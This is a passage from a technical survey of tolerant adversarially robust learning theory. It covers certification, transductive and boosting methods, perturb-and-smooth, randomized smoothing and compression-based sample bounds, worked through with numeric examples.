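Suppose that 50 of 1000 training examples are bad and a = 0.1. The algorithm can return any halfspace that fails on at most 55 examples. If the current halfspace fails on 60, at least 10 of those are good, so a random choice among the 60 is good with probability at least 1/6. In general this probability is at least a/2, and with the coin toss each round goes well with probability at least a/4.

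If every choice is good, the online learner cannot fail M + 1 times, so the algorithm must return a good halfspace. A single run succeeds with probability at least (a/4)^(M+1). This probability is tiny, but repeating the run about (4/a)^(M+1) times and keeping the best halfspace makes the algorithm reliable.

The gap matters because M contains 1/ν². For R = 0.25, the term 1/(ν²R²) is 64 if r is half of R, and it rises to 1936 if γ = 0.1, as in the running example. M is the exponent in the number of runs, so the method is impractical when the gap and margin are small, even though its running time is polynomial in d for a fixed p-norm. The bound goes to infinity as ν goes to zero.

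The same exponent explains why the norms differ. For the maximum norm, M contains log d, and a constant raised to the power log d is a power of d. With d = 10 and R = 0.25, ignoring constants and the dependence on ν, the factor is 10^16 for the maximum norm and 2^16 for the Euclidean norm. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that other proper learners face a similar limit, assuming that even approximating 3SAT takes exponential time. For some small constant ν, no proper learner with a factor of 1.5 can make the exponent of d grow more slowly than 1/R². They left open whether a much larger gap, such as ν = 0.9, would allow a faster learner.

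The 2020 theorem uses on the order of p/(ε²ν²R²) examples for a p-norm. This number does not depend on d, so in very high dimensions it can be smaller than the ordinary bound of order d/ε². It is larger in the running example, where p = 2, R = 0.25 and γ = 0.1 give a factor of 3872 in front of 1/ε², compared with 10 for the ordinary bound.

### Checking a classifier from outside

The algorithms so far can inspect a classifier's formula, but someone who buys a classifier may only be able to submit inputs and see labels. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, asked when such a user can measure robustness. Their certifier receives a random sample of inputs and may query the classifier h at any points, up to a fixed number of queries. It must estimate err(h, U) to within ε, for every h in a class and every distribution.

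Estimating ordinary error takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, with one query each. To estimate robust error, the certifier must also check, for each sampled x, whether h changes its label anywhere in U(x), which usually contains infinitely many points.

A few queries are sometimes enough to check robustness exactly, without a gap. Suppose h is a halfspace in the plane and the adversary can change the coordinates of x by at most 1 in total. U(x) is then a diamond with four corners. Any line that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the centre x, so five queries, at x and the four corners, show whether the adversary can change h's prediction.

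If U(x) is a disc of radius 1, no number of queries is enough for the certifier, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points. To prove this, Ashtiani and colleagues put the whole distribution on one point, so that the robust error is either 0 or 1. They answer each query so that some lines consistent with all the answers so far cut the disc and others miss it. Whenever the certifier stops, its verdict is wrong for at least one of these lines. The proof covers deterministic certifiers and leaves the randomized case open.

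Ashtiani and colleagues therefore defined tolerant certification. The certifier's estimate may lie anywhere between err(h, U) − ε and err(h, V) + ε. In the plane, the certifier must report a violation if the line cuts the inner disc of radius 1 and must not report one if the line misses the outer disc of radius 1 + γ. If the line cuts only the ring between them, either answer is acceptable.

Now the certifier can query the corners of a regular polygon that contains the inner disc and lies inside the outer one. Any line that cuts the inner disc separates at least one corner from the centre, while a line that misses the outer disc leaves all the corners on the same side. A polygon with n corners fits if (1+γ)·cos(π/n) is at least 1, so the smallest n is 8 for γ = 0.1, 23 for γ = 0.01 and 71 for γ = 0.001. The number of queries per input grows like 1/√γ, while the number of inputs stays of order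 1/ε² for every γ.

Tolerance does not help with some classes, such as the classifiers on the plane that each label a single point p as 1 and everything else as 0. This class has VC dimension 1. After any finite number of queries that all return 0, p may still be an unqueried point inside the inner disc, or it may lie outside the outer disc. The robust error at x is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, for both radii, so a gap between the radii makes no difference. By contrast, a halfspace that cuts well into the disc mislabels a whole region, which a few well-placed queries can find.

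### From few queries to few examples

The same paper relates the number of queries needed to find attacks to the number of examples needed for learning. Suppose an adversary with only query access can find an attack on every vulnerable input, using a constant number of queries per input, all inside U(x). Suppose also that some compression scheme can rebuild a suitable member of H from about v·log m of the m training examples. Then on the order of v/ε² examples are enough in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the leading factor is 10, compared with 20,470 in the 2019 bound.

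The adversary's queries replace the infinite perturbation sets. If two classifiers in H agree on the training inputs and on all the queried points, they have the same robust loss on the training data, since otherwise the adversary would miss an attack on one of them. The learner can therefore compress a finite set of labelled points. Each queried point belongs to a known training example, so a few extra bits are enough to recover it, and the argument does not use the dual VC dimension.

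This theorem has no gap, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. Halfspaces with round discs are robustly learnable with few examples, but they don't satisfy the condition because no finite number of queries finds every attack. Ashtiani and colleagues later traced the idea of tolerance to this work on certification. When they applied tolerance to learning, the gap removed the dependence on v* from their bounds, which reduced the number of examples in those bounds.

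## 2021 to 2022: competing with classifiers that withstand two perturbations in a row

The gaps in the 2019 and 2020 work reduced computing time and queries. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 used a gap to infer how a classifier labels an original input when only the perturbed one is available. Their results hold for any perturbation sets, including those not defined by a distance, so they construct the reference set from the perturbation sets instead of using a ball with a larger radius.

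### Working back from a perturbed input

Someone who receives a perturbed input z does not know which x it came from. The inverse perturbation set U⁻¹(z) contains all the candidates, that is, every point that the adversary could have moved to z:

U⁻¹(z) = {x : z is in U(x)}.

The enlarged set U⁻¹(U(x)) consists of all the candidates for any z that the adversary can reach from x. A point belongs to it exactly when its perturbation set intersects U(x). In this section, V(x) stands for this set.

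If U(x) is the ball of radius r around x, then U⁻¹(z) is the ball of radius r around z, because distance is symmetric. Two inputs that can both be perturbed to z are at most r + r = 2r apart. Conversely, in Euclidean space, any two points up to 2r apart can both be perturbed to their midpoint. So V(x) is the ball of radius 2r around x, and γ = 1.

Ashtiani and colleagues describe the enlarged set V(x) as two perturbations in succession, which is accurate when the perturbation sets are balls. In general, the second step is a perturbation in reverse. For example, if the adversary can increase a number by up to 1 but cannot decrease it, U(x) runs from x to x + 1 and V(x) runs from x − 1 to x + 1, whereas two increases in a row could lead to x + 2.

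A gap of γ = 1 is large. In ten dimensions, the reference ball has 1024 times the volume of the actual one, compared with 2.6 times for γ = 0.1. For the two inputs at −1 and +1, the gap raises the benchmark error from 0 to 1/2 whenever r is at least 0.5 and below 1. With γ = 0.1, this happens only when r is between about 0.91 and 1.

### Labelling a batch that the adversary has already changed

In many applications, test inputs arrive in batches. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied transductive learners, which label one given batch. The learners in the previous sections are inductive, which means they produce a classifier for all future inputs.

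The process starts with n labelled training examples and n test examples from the same distribution. The adversary sees all of them, including the test labels, and knows the learner's algorithm. It moves each training and test input x to a point z in U(x) but cannot change the labels. The learner receives the moved training inputs with their labels and the moved test inputs without labels. Its error is the fraction of test inputs it labels wrongly.

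The learner searches H for a classifier h that meets two conditions:

1. For every training input z with label y, h gives the label y to all of U⁻¹(z).
2. For every test input z, h gives all of U⁻¹(z) the same label as z, whichever label that is.

It then labels each test input z with h(z). For balls, the conditions mean that h must not change its label within distance r of any input the learner has received.

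Such a classifier exists if some h* in H has robust error zero on V. Since z lies in U(x), the whole of U⁻¹(z) lies in V(x), where h* labels every point correctly. This assumes that the adversary may leave an input unchanged, as with balls. The radius doubles because z can be r away from x and U⁻¹(z) extends another r beyond z.

Any h that meets the conditions works because x always lies in U⁻¹(z), so h gives x and z the same label even though the learner never sees x. Therefore h labels all the original training inputs correctly, and it mislabels a moved test input only if it also mislabels the original. The remaining step, which no longer involves the adversary, is to bound the test errors of a classifier that makes no errors on n ordinary training examples.

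Drawing n training and n test examples is equivalent to drawing 2n examples and splitting them at random. If a labelling of the 2n inputs contains s errors, the probability that all of them fall into the test half is at most 2^(−s). By Sauer's lemma, H can label the 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^v ways. The probability that any of these labellings has no training errors and more than εn test errors is therefore at most (2n)^v · 2^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

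test error ≤ (v log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n if opt(V) = 0.

For v = 10 and 95% confidence, the bound is 11.4% with n = 1000 and 1.5% with n = 10,000.

### Why v* does not appear

The adversary can influence which h the learner chooses, but every possible choice labels the 2n original inputs in one of about (2n)^v ways. The proof only has to count these labelings, not the patterns of robust loss, so it works even when the robust loss class is rich.

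An inductive learner has to choose its classifier before the adversary chooses a perturbation, so the classifier must be right on all of U(x) for a new input x. The 2019 learner used a vote to do this, and its bound depended on v* because the number of voters did. The transductive learner doesn't need a vote, because h only has to be constant around the one point the adversary has already chosen.

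The class on 300 inputs that no proper inductive learner could learn is easy to learn in this setting. Each of its classifiers labels everything 1 except for private points near 100 of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are far enough apart that balls of radius 2r around them do not overlap. The transductive learner picks a classifier with no private point within r of any input it has received. This classifier labels the whole batch correctly, though it may fail on inputs outside the batch or at other points near the test inputs. The learner is proper because the classifier is in H.

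The gap alone would not have made this possible. Montasser and colleagues note that for some classes of finite VC dimension, every proper inductive learner fails even if opt(V) = 0.

They also prove the bound using a dimension that is at most v and sometimes much smaller. It counts only labellings in which, for each input, h is constant on some set U⁻¹(z) containing that input. In the earlier example of an adversary who can move any input anywhere, v is infinite, but the new dimension is 1 because only the constant classifiers qualify.

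### When no classifier is perfect on the larger set

In the agnostic case, the learner computes, for each h, the share of training inputs that violate condition 1 and the share of test inputs that violate condition 2. It picks the h that minimizes the larger share. The best classifier on V has both shares close to opt(V), so the chosen h does too.

The ordinary error of h on the original training inputs is then at most about opt(V), and by uniform convergence so is its error on the original test inputs. For a further share of up to opt(V) of the test inputs, h may label z differently from x. The two shares add up to

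test error ≤ 2·opt(V) + O(√((v + log(1/δ))/n)).

If the best classifier fails on 5% of examples at radius 2r, the learner may fail on 10% at radius r, plus the sampling term. This is weaker than the tolerant guarantee, which does not multiply opt(V) by a factor. Montasser and colleagues also give a version that replaces v with the smaller dimension, but its factor is 3 and its sampling term has an extra logarithm.

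At r = 0.95, the two-point example has opt(V) = 1/2, so the bound allows an error of 1 and guarantees nothing. The exact conditions of the realizable case also fail here. If the adversary moves the test input −1 to −0.05, a threshold that is constant within 0.95 of this point must lie at 0.9 or further right, or to the left of −1. If both original points appear unmoved in the training data, condition 1 requires a threshold between −0.05 and 0.05. No threshold meets both conditions, although the threshold at 0 has robust error zero on U.

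### From a batch to a single input

Without an adversary, a transductive learner can also label a single new input. It mixes the new input with held-out training inputs and treats them all as a test batch, so the new input is no more likely than the others to be mislabeled.

When there is an adversary, the held-out inputs would also have to be perturbed, and the learner does not know how the adversary would have perturbed them. If the learner leaves them unperturbed, the adversary can concentrate on getting the one new input mislabeled. In a real batch, the adversary must choose a single set of perturbations for all the inputs, and one wrong label hardly changes the average error.

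Montasser and colleagues therefore left open whether an inductive learner could achieve similar bounds against opt(V), and whether a transductive learner could compete with opt(U). In 2026, Montasser gave an inductive learner with no gap and sample complexity linear in v. Since any inductive learner can label a batch one input at a time, this result answers both questions in the realizable case, at least for training data that the adversary has not changed.

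Before that, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tried to reduce the benchmark radius by letting the learner refuse to label an input. A refusal counts as an error only if the adversary did not perturb that input. For balls, their theorem assumes that a perfect classifier exists at radius 2r/3.

Suppose h is right at x and constant within r/3 of the point one third of the way from x to z. Then h is right at that point and at the point two thirds of the way to z. The learner answers h(z) only if h is constant within r/3 of z. The two-thirds point lies within that distance, so any answer the learner gives is correct.

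However, the learner isn't given the locations of the marks. It searches for a classifier that is constant within r/3 of every point up to 2r/3 from z, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it may find none. The weaker assumption therefore makes an answer reliable but doesn't guarantee that the learner can give one. In Euclidean space, a classifier that meets the search condition is constant on the ball of radius r around z, which the 2021 learner already required.

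A practical version of their method reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. The new method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the test batch and can abstain from classifying an input.

### Boosting a learner that is rarely robust

Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) use the enlarged set differently in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*. They start from a learner whose classifiers have low ordinary error but resist perturbations on only a small fraction β of the data, say 10%. They ask whether repeated calls to this learner can produce a classifier that is robust on 90% of the data. If β is above 1/2, ordinary boosting with the robust loss is enough. Below 1/2, most of the combined classifiers may fail on the same input, and then a majority vote gives no protection.

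Blum and colleagues assume that some target classifier has zero robust error on U. A barely robust learner must then return, with high probability, a classifier h that has ordinary error at most a small ε′ and is constant on V(x) for at least a fraction β of the inputs x.

The algorithm turns each h into a selective classifier that may abstain. Given z, the selective classifier outputs a label only if h gives this label to all of U⁻¹(z). This has two consequences:

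- If h is constant on V(x), the selective classifier never abstains on U(x), because U⁻¹(z) lies in V(x) for every z in U(x).
- If it outputs a label for some z in U(x), this is the label h(x), because x lies in U⁻¹(z). The adversary can make it abstain but can't make it output a different label.

The boosting algorithm uses these properties as follows:

1. Call the base learner on examples from the data distribution to obtain h₁.
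2. Draw new examples and keep only those on which the adversary can make every selective classifier so far abstain. Call the base learner on them to obtain the next classifier.
3. Repeat for ln(2/ε)/β rounds in total.
4. To label z, go through the selective classifiers in order and use the first one that does not abstain.

Each round covers at least a fraction β of what was left, so at most (1−β)^t remains uncovered after t rounds, and at most ε/2 after the last. Covered inputs can be mislabeled only through ordinary errors. Round t adds at most (1−β)^(t−1)·ε′ of these, which sums to at most ε′/β over all rounds. With ε′ = βε/2, this is at most another ε/2, so the robust error on U is at most ε.

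For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes 30 calls. It may need up to about 1200 times as many examples as a single call, because later rounds discard most of the examples they draw. The base learner's ordinary error must be at most 0.5%, a strict requirement that becomes stricter as ε falls.

Blum and colleagues remove the dependence on ε by boosting twice. They first run the algorithm only until the robust error is at most 1/3, which takes about 18 calls for β = 0.1, and then use the whole procedure as a weak learner for ordinary boosting. This makes the required ordinary error β/6, or 1.7% for the same β.

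The number of calls does not include all the computation, because to decide whether to abstain, the algorithm must also check h on all of U⁻¹(z), which can be infinite. The sample bound also depends on how many examples the base learner needs, so the theorem alone does not show that the number of examples needed for robust learning is linear in v.

For the two points at −1 and +1 with r = 0.95, the method combines two selective classifiers to reach robust error zero on U, although no single classifier has an error below 1/2 on V. The first uses a threshold at 0.95, which labels both points correctly. This threshold is constant within 1.9 of −1 but not of +1, so β = 1/2. Its selective classifier outputs 1 for every perturbation of −1, and for perturbations of +1 it abstains or outputs the correct label 0. The next round contains only +1, and a threshold far to the left labels everything nearby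 0.

### Why the base learner needs the larger set

Blum and colleagues prove that their requirement is necessary, in the sense that any learner that achieves robust error ε < 1/4 on U can be turned into a barely robust learner on V. If the original learner returns ĥ, the new one returns a classifier g that outputs 1 on the enlarged set V(x) around every input x for which ĥ outputs 1 on all of U(x), and 0 everywhere else.

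By construction, g is constant on V(x) for each of these inputs. It also outputs 0 on inputs that ĥ robustly labels 0. If such an input lay in one of the enlarged sets, its perturbation set would share a point with the perturbation set of an input that ĥ robustly labels 1, and ĥ would have to give that point both labels. So g can differ from ĥ only on inputs where ĥ is not robust, and the ordinary error of g is at most 2ε.

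The same construction works with the labels swapped. The learner uses fresh examples to find which label is more common among the robust inputs, then expands that one. This gives β = (1−ε)/2, or 45% for ε = 0.1. Barely robust learning on V is therefore equivalent to highly robust learning on U, up to the exact error levels.

Blum and colleagues show that being barely robust on U is not enough for boosting. Their counterexample has infinitely many columns of three points each. In every column, the adversary can move both the top and the bottom point to the middle. Every classifier in the class labels the top points 1 and the bottom points 0, and the class contains one classifier for each way of labelling the middle points.

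If the target is robust on the data, the inputs drawn from each column are either all top inputs or all bottom inputs, whichever match the target's label for the middle point. A learner that labels the middle points at random, without any data, makes no ordinary errors and is robust on half of the inputs on average. No learner can guarantee a robust error below 1/2, because the data contain no information about the middle points of columns it has not seen.

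The random learner has β = 0 on the enlarged set. The perturbation sets of a column's top and bottom points both contain the middle point, so each point lies in the other's enlarged set, and every classifier in the class gives the two points different labels. The example does not conflict with the 2019 theorem because the class has infinite VC dimension.

### Two uses of the same set, and no small gap

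The transductive work uses the enlarged set to define the benchmark, so an exact guarantee requires some classifier in H to be perfect on the data at radius 2r. The boosting work requires only that a perfect classifier exist at radius r, and its final guarantee has no gap. The larger radius applies to the base learner, which must be correct at that radius on a fraction β of the inputs in each round. Boosting therefore succeeds on the two points at r = 0.95, while the transductive learner does not.

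For deep learning, Blum and colleagues suggest training a network to be robust at radius 2r, then training the next network only on the training examples where the first is not robust. They leave open whether adversarial training would keep making progress on the remaining examples.

Neither method works with a small gap, because both rely on x being in the set they check around z. Ashtiani and colleagues express this in terms of the smoothing set, which for the transductive result is W(z) = U⁻¹(z) and, for balls, has radius r. If the radius of W(z) were only 0.1r, x would lie outside it whenever the adversary moved the input by more than 0.1r. A classifier could then be constant on W(z) and still label x and z differently, and both proofs would fail.

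Blum and colleagues' necessity results concern what a base learner must provide and do not cover sets between U(x) and V(x), so they do not show that a tolerant learner needs γ = 1. A small gap requires distances, which Ashtiani and colleagues used in 2022 to obtain guarantees for any γ above zero in the inductive setting.

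## 2022: random perturbation, smoothing and compression

The guarantees for small gaps come from two inductive learners that Ashtiani and colleagues described in 2022. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference in February 2023. The number of examples each learner needs grows linearly with v and depends on γ but not on r. The bound is exponential in the dimension d for the simple learner and linear in d for the complicated one. The complicated learner also works when no classifier in H is perfect.

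### Why the radius is uncertain

Robust learning without a gap evaluates the learner on one exact choice of perturbation sets. Ashtiani and colleagues object that this choice is partly arbitrary. People agree that a slight change to an image should not change its label, but they can't say whether the perturbation radius should be 8 grey levels or 9. The parameter γ represents the user's uncertainty about this radius.

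The distance does not have to be Euclidean. With a suitable distance, a small change can also be a slight rotation of an image, a little fog, or a change in the features that a network computes from the image.

The tolerant guarantee protects against perturbations up to r, and the larger radius only relaxes the benchmark. Someone who believes that the adversary's reach lies between r and 1.1r would therefore have to set the actual radius to 1.1r to be protected over the whole range. With γ = 0.1, the reference radius would then be 1.21r, and the benchmark error might be higher.

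### Learning for a family of perturbation sets

Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, deal with the same uncertainty without a larger benchmark. Their learner knows a family of candidate perturbation sets, such as all balls around x, but not which candidate U* the adversary uses. It must nevertheless achieve

err(output, U*) ≤ opt(U*) + ε.

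This is possible if opt(U*) = 0 and the family is totally ordered, meaning that one of any two candidates contains the other, as with balls of different radii. The learner looks for the largest candidate for which some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the training data. That candidate contains U*, so the classifier makes no robust training errors under U* either.

For two points at −1 and +1 with open balls around them, the largest possible radius is 1, and only the threshold at 0 classifies both balls correctly at that radius. This threshold is also correct at r = 0.95, where the tolerant guarantee with γ = 0.1 allows an error of 1/2. Lechner and colleagues use this search in place of RERM in the 2019 compression learner. Their sample bound is therefore exponential in v, of order v·2^v·log(1/δ)/ε, where v·2^v is 10,240 for v = 10.

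If no classifier is perfect on U*, the training data may give no clue about which candidate is the true one. Lechner and colleagues show this with three inputs. The left one has label 1 and probability 1/4, the right one has label 0 and probability 3/4, and the middle one never occurs in the data. Under both candidates the adversary can move the left input to the middle. Under the larger candidate it can move the right input there too. H contains two classifiers, which differ only on the middle point:

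| Label of the middle point | Robust error on the smaller candidate | Robust error on the larger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A learner's error exceeds the benchmark by 1/2 if it chooses label 1 and the larger candidate is true, and by 1/4 if it chooses 0 and the smaller candidate is true. More data cannot help, because the samples look the same in both cases.

Tolerance makes this problem solvable by weakening the requirement. Let U be the smaller candidate and V the larger. Then opt(V) = 1/4, and both classifiers meet the tolerant guarantee. But if the learner outputs the classifier with label 1 and the adversary uses the larger sets, the robust error is 3/4.

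Lechner and colleagues recover the agnostic case with a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and an input, the oracle either confirms that no allowed perturbation changes the label or returns one that does. In the three-point example, one query identifies the true candidate. The oracle finds an attack on the classifier with middle label 1 at the right-hand input only if the larger candidate is true. Their general method needs on the order of m² queries for m examples.

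Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had used the same oracle in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) for a learner that knows nothing about the perturbation sets. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, such a learner succeeds exactly when the class is online learnable, meaning that a learner can see examples one at a time and make only a bounded number of mistakes in total. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but are not online learnable, so the learner needs some knowledge of the sets even for this simple class.

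The family approach thus requires either a perfect classifier at the true radius or an oracle that reveals the adversary's reach. Tolerant learning needs neither, but the user has to specify r in advance and accept the best classifier's error at a larger radius.

### Perturb, train once, vote

Ashtiani and colleagues call their simple learner Tolerant Perturb-and-Smooth (TPaS). It assumes tolerant realizability, opt(V) = 0, and has three steps:

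1. Replace each training input x with a random point from V(x), the ball of radius (1+γ)r, and keep the label.
2. Run an ordinary, non-robust learner for H once on these perturbed examples to obtain a classifier h.
3. Label a new input z with the majority label that h gives to the points of W(z), the ball of radius γr around z.

Training involves no search for attacks. Because opt(V) = 0, some classifier in H labels both the original and the perturbed examples correctly. Learning from the perturbed examples is therefore a realizable problem, and the ordinary learner needs about (v + log(1/δ))/ε₀ of them to reach an error of ε₀ on perturbed data.

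Defining both the random point and the majority requires a notion of volume. In Euclidean space this is ordinary volume. In other metric spaces, Ashtiani and colleagues use a doubling measure, under which doubling a ball's radius multiplies its measure by at most a fixed factor. Every complete metric space with finite doubling dimension has such a measure.

### Comparing the volumes of two balls

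The ordinary learner guarantees only that h is rarely wrong at a random point of V(x), but the adversary picks the worst point of U(x). The proof handles this difference by comparing volumes.

Let p be the share of V(x) that h mislabels, and let z be any point in U(x). All of W(z) then lies inside V(x). In the worst case, everything that h mislabels in V(x) also lies in W(z). The share of W(z) that h mislabels is therefore at most

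p · vol(V(x))/vol(W(z)) = p · ((1+γ)r/(γr))^d = p · (1 + 1/γ)^d.

The radius r cancels, which is why it does not appear in the sample bound. Now define

β = (1/3) · (1 + 1/γ)^(−d).

If p is at most β, then h mislabels at most a third of W(z), so the majority vote at z is correct. This holds for every z in U(x), so the smoothed classifier has robust loss 0 on the example.

For γ = 0.1, the radius of V(x) is 11 times that of W(z). So h may mislabel 1/33 of V(x) (about 3%) on a line, 1/363 in the plane, and about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ in ten dimensions.

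In a general metric space, the measure of a ball need not be proportional to a power of its radius, but the doubling property gives a similar bound. V(x) fits inside the ball of radius 2(1+γ)r around z. For γ = 0.1, this radius is 22 times that of W(z), so doubling the radius of W(z) five times is enough to contain V(x). If each doubling multiplies the measure by at most 2^d, the measure of V(x) is at most 32^d times that of W(z), instead of 11^d times. Ashtiani and colleagues absorb such differences into a constant in the exponent.

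### From average error to robust error

The average of the share p over the data distribution is the error ε₀ of h on perturbed examples. By Markov's inequality, p exceeds β on at most a fraction ε₀/β of the examples. The smoothed classifier is robust on all the others, so its robust error is at most ε₀/β.

To reach a robust error of ε, the ordinary learner must therefore reach ε₀ = βε. In Euclidean space this takes on the order of

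((v + log(1/δ))/ε) · (1 + 1/γ)^d

examples. The running example gives 10 × 11^10, or about 2.6 × 10^11, while the 2019 bound without a gap is at most 20,470. With v = 10 and γ = 0.1, TPaS can have the lower bound only up to d = 3, where its leading factor is 13,310. At d = 10, it can win only if v is at least 34 and v* is close to its maximum. A much larger gap helps too: with γ = 1, the running example gives 10,240.

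The method can need exponentially many training examples, so the exponential factor is not merely the result of a loose proof. Suppose all the data lie at one input x with label 1, and H contains two classifiers. One labels everything 1, and the other does the same except on the ball W(z) around some point z in U(x), which it labels 0. In the running example, a random point of V(x) falls in this ball with probability 1/11^10, so after a billion training examples there is still a 96% chance that none has landed there. The ordinary learner may then return the second classifier, which makes the majority vote at z wrong. RERM on V would reject that classifier after one example.

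Labelling a new input takes far less computation than training. The learner can estimate the majority from random points in W(z), though it cannot compute it exactly. If h mislabels at most a third of W(z), the majority of n random points is wrong with probability at most e^(−n/18). This probability is below 1% with 83 points and below one in a million with 249, whatever the dimension. The bound applies to a single z that the adversary chooses before the learner draws the points. An adversary who can try many perturbations and watch the answers has more chances to find an unlucky draw, so the learner has to draw more points.

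### Why the method fails without a gap

Ashtiani and colleagues use thresholds and the two points −1 and +1 to show that this method needs the gap. The adversary can move each point by less than 1, so the perturbation sets are the open intervals from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2. The threshold at 0 has robust error zero, and every other threshold has robust error at least 1/2.

Without a gap, the method draws its training points from these same intervals. Every threshold between the rightmost point with label 1 and the leftmost point with label 0 fits the perturbed data. More examples narrow this range, but it always extends to both sides of 0. If the ordinary learner places the threshold at a training point, or halfway between the two nearest ones, the threshold is exactly 0 with probability zero. The robust error then stays at 1/2 however much data the learner gets. A learner biased toward 0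 would succeed here but fail on the same problem shifted slightly to one side. A vote over a small interval doesn't help, because smoothing a threshold symmetrically leaves it where it was.

With a gap between the two radii, the training points only need to land in intervals of positive width. Let r = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, so that V has radius 0.99 and the problem is tolerantly realizable. The adversary can now move −1 only as far as −0.1 and +1 only as far as 0.1, while the random training points can come within 0.01 of 0. The output is robust if at least one training point with label 1 lands between −0.1 and −0.01 and at least one with label 0 lands between 0.01 and 0.1. Each example lands in the left interval with probability 1/44 and in the right interval with the same probability. With 200 examples, both intervals contain a point in about 98% of samples.

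### Randomized smoothing in practice

Practitioners had used the same combination of noisy training and voting before anyone had a PAC guarantee for it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) trained image classifiers on images with added Gaussian noise, then labelled each new image with the class that the trained classifier most often gives to noisy copies of it. If there are two classes and the trained classifier picks one of them with probability q under noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier provably gives the same label to every input within Euclidean distance σΦ⁻¹(q) of the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, this certified distance is 1.16.

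On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, compared with 100 copies and 0.15 seconds for predicting a label without a certificate.

As in TPaS, training on noise is essential. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor performance of smoothing on an ordinary classifier to that classifier's lack of robustness to Gaussian noise.

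The scale of the vote differs, however. Cohen and colleagues use noise much larger than the perturbations they certify, so that a perturbation has little effect on the vote. TPaS votes over a ball of radius γr, which for γ = 0.1 is a tenth of the adversary's reach, and relies on the training noise to cover the rest.

The formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies a single image for any base classifier and does not contain d, but it does not give a number of training examples that is enough to make q high on new images. The theorem on TPaS gives such a number, assuming that opt(V) = 0. Its proof would not carry over directly to Gaussian noise, which can move an input any distance, including to points outside V(x), where even a classifier that is perfect on V may be wrong.

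Randomized smoothing remains important because it works with large networks of any architecture, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art in robustness certification. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that smoothing can wrongly certify an image that an adversary can attack, though the probability of this is usually below 0.1%, and that each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network.

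### Boosting to a tiny error

TPaS needs many examples because it requires an ordinary learner to reach an error of βε on new data, and the number of examples is inversely proportional to this error. The other learner of Ashtiani and colleagues uses boosting to achieve a tiny error on the training data only, and sample compression to extend the guarantee to new data. Boosting reduces the training error exponentially with the number of rounds, so reaching an error of β takes only about ln(1/β) rounds.

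As in 2019, a classifier that has zero robust error on m training examples and can be rebuilt from a few of them also has low robust error on new data. Tolerance makes such a classifier easier to find. A tolerant compression scheme has to work only when some classifier in H is perfect on the larger perturbations V of every training example, and the classifier it rebuilds has to be perfect only on the smaller perturbations U.

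Like the 2019 learner, the scheme inflates the training data, but with all the points in V(x) instead of U(x). It measures error on this infinite set by picking a random training example and then a random point in its V(x). Boosting produces a majority vote g whose error under this measure is at most β/m.

The m in the denominator is needed for the worst case, where all the errors of g lie in a single V(x). Each training example accounts for a fraction 1/m of the measure, so even then the errors make up at most a fraction β of V(x). By the volume lemma, smoothing g over W then removes every error on U(x), so the smoothed vote has zero robust error on U for all the training examples.

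Boosting needs a finite data set, so the scheme works on a finite selection of inflated points. By uniform convergence, some finite selection represents the inflated set so well that any vote with error at most β/(2m) on the selection has error at most β/m on the whole set. If every voter has weighted error at most 1/3, the vote's error after T rounds is at most e^(−T/18). So

T = 18 ln(2m/β)

rounds are enough.

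Each voter must also have a short description. The 2019 argument for finding voters still works with V in place of U, so the scheme stores on the order of v examples per voter and recovers the voter by running RERM on those examples with respect to V. The final smoothing is a fixed operation, so the scheme stores nothing for it. The scheme does not keep the finite selection either, so the size of that selection does not matter.

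### Why the dimension enters only linearly

Altogether the scheme stores of order v·ln(m/β) examples. Since

ln(1/β) = ln 3 + d·ln(1 + 1/γ),

the factor that was exponential in d for TPaS becomes linear. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples that suffices in the tolerantly realizable case is

(v·d·ln(1 + 1/γ) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

In the running example, v·d·ln(1 + 1/γ) = 10 × 10 × ln 11, or about 240. The leading factors of the two learners, with v = 10 and γ = 0.1, grow very differently with the dimension:

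| d | Perturb-and-smooth | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 24 |
| 3 | 13,310 | 72 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^11 | 240 |
| 784 | about 10^817 | 18,800 |

The last row corresponds to images of 28 by 28 pixels. The compression bound also depends only weakly on the gap γ. At d = 10, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the factor from 240 to 691. The factor still goes to infinity as γ goes to zero, so the proof does not cover learning without a gap.

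The dual dimension v* is missing here because the vote may be wrong on a tiny part of V(x), since the smoothing step corrects those errors within U(x). In 2019, Montasser and colleagues needed a vote that was right at every point of every perturbation set, and they used v* to limit the number of voters.

In effect, d·ln(1 + 1/γ) replaces v*. It is about 24 in the running example, so the tolerant bound is lower only for classes with v* above 24. For a class with v* = v = 10, as for halfspaces, the tolerant bound is 240, while the 2019 bound is 100 and requires no gap. In 784 dimensions, the tolerant bound is 18,800, only slightly below the worst case of 20,470. The gain is largest for classes with a large v* in spaces of moderate dimension.

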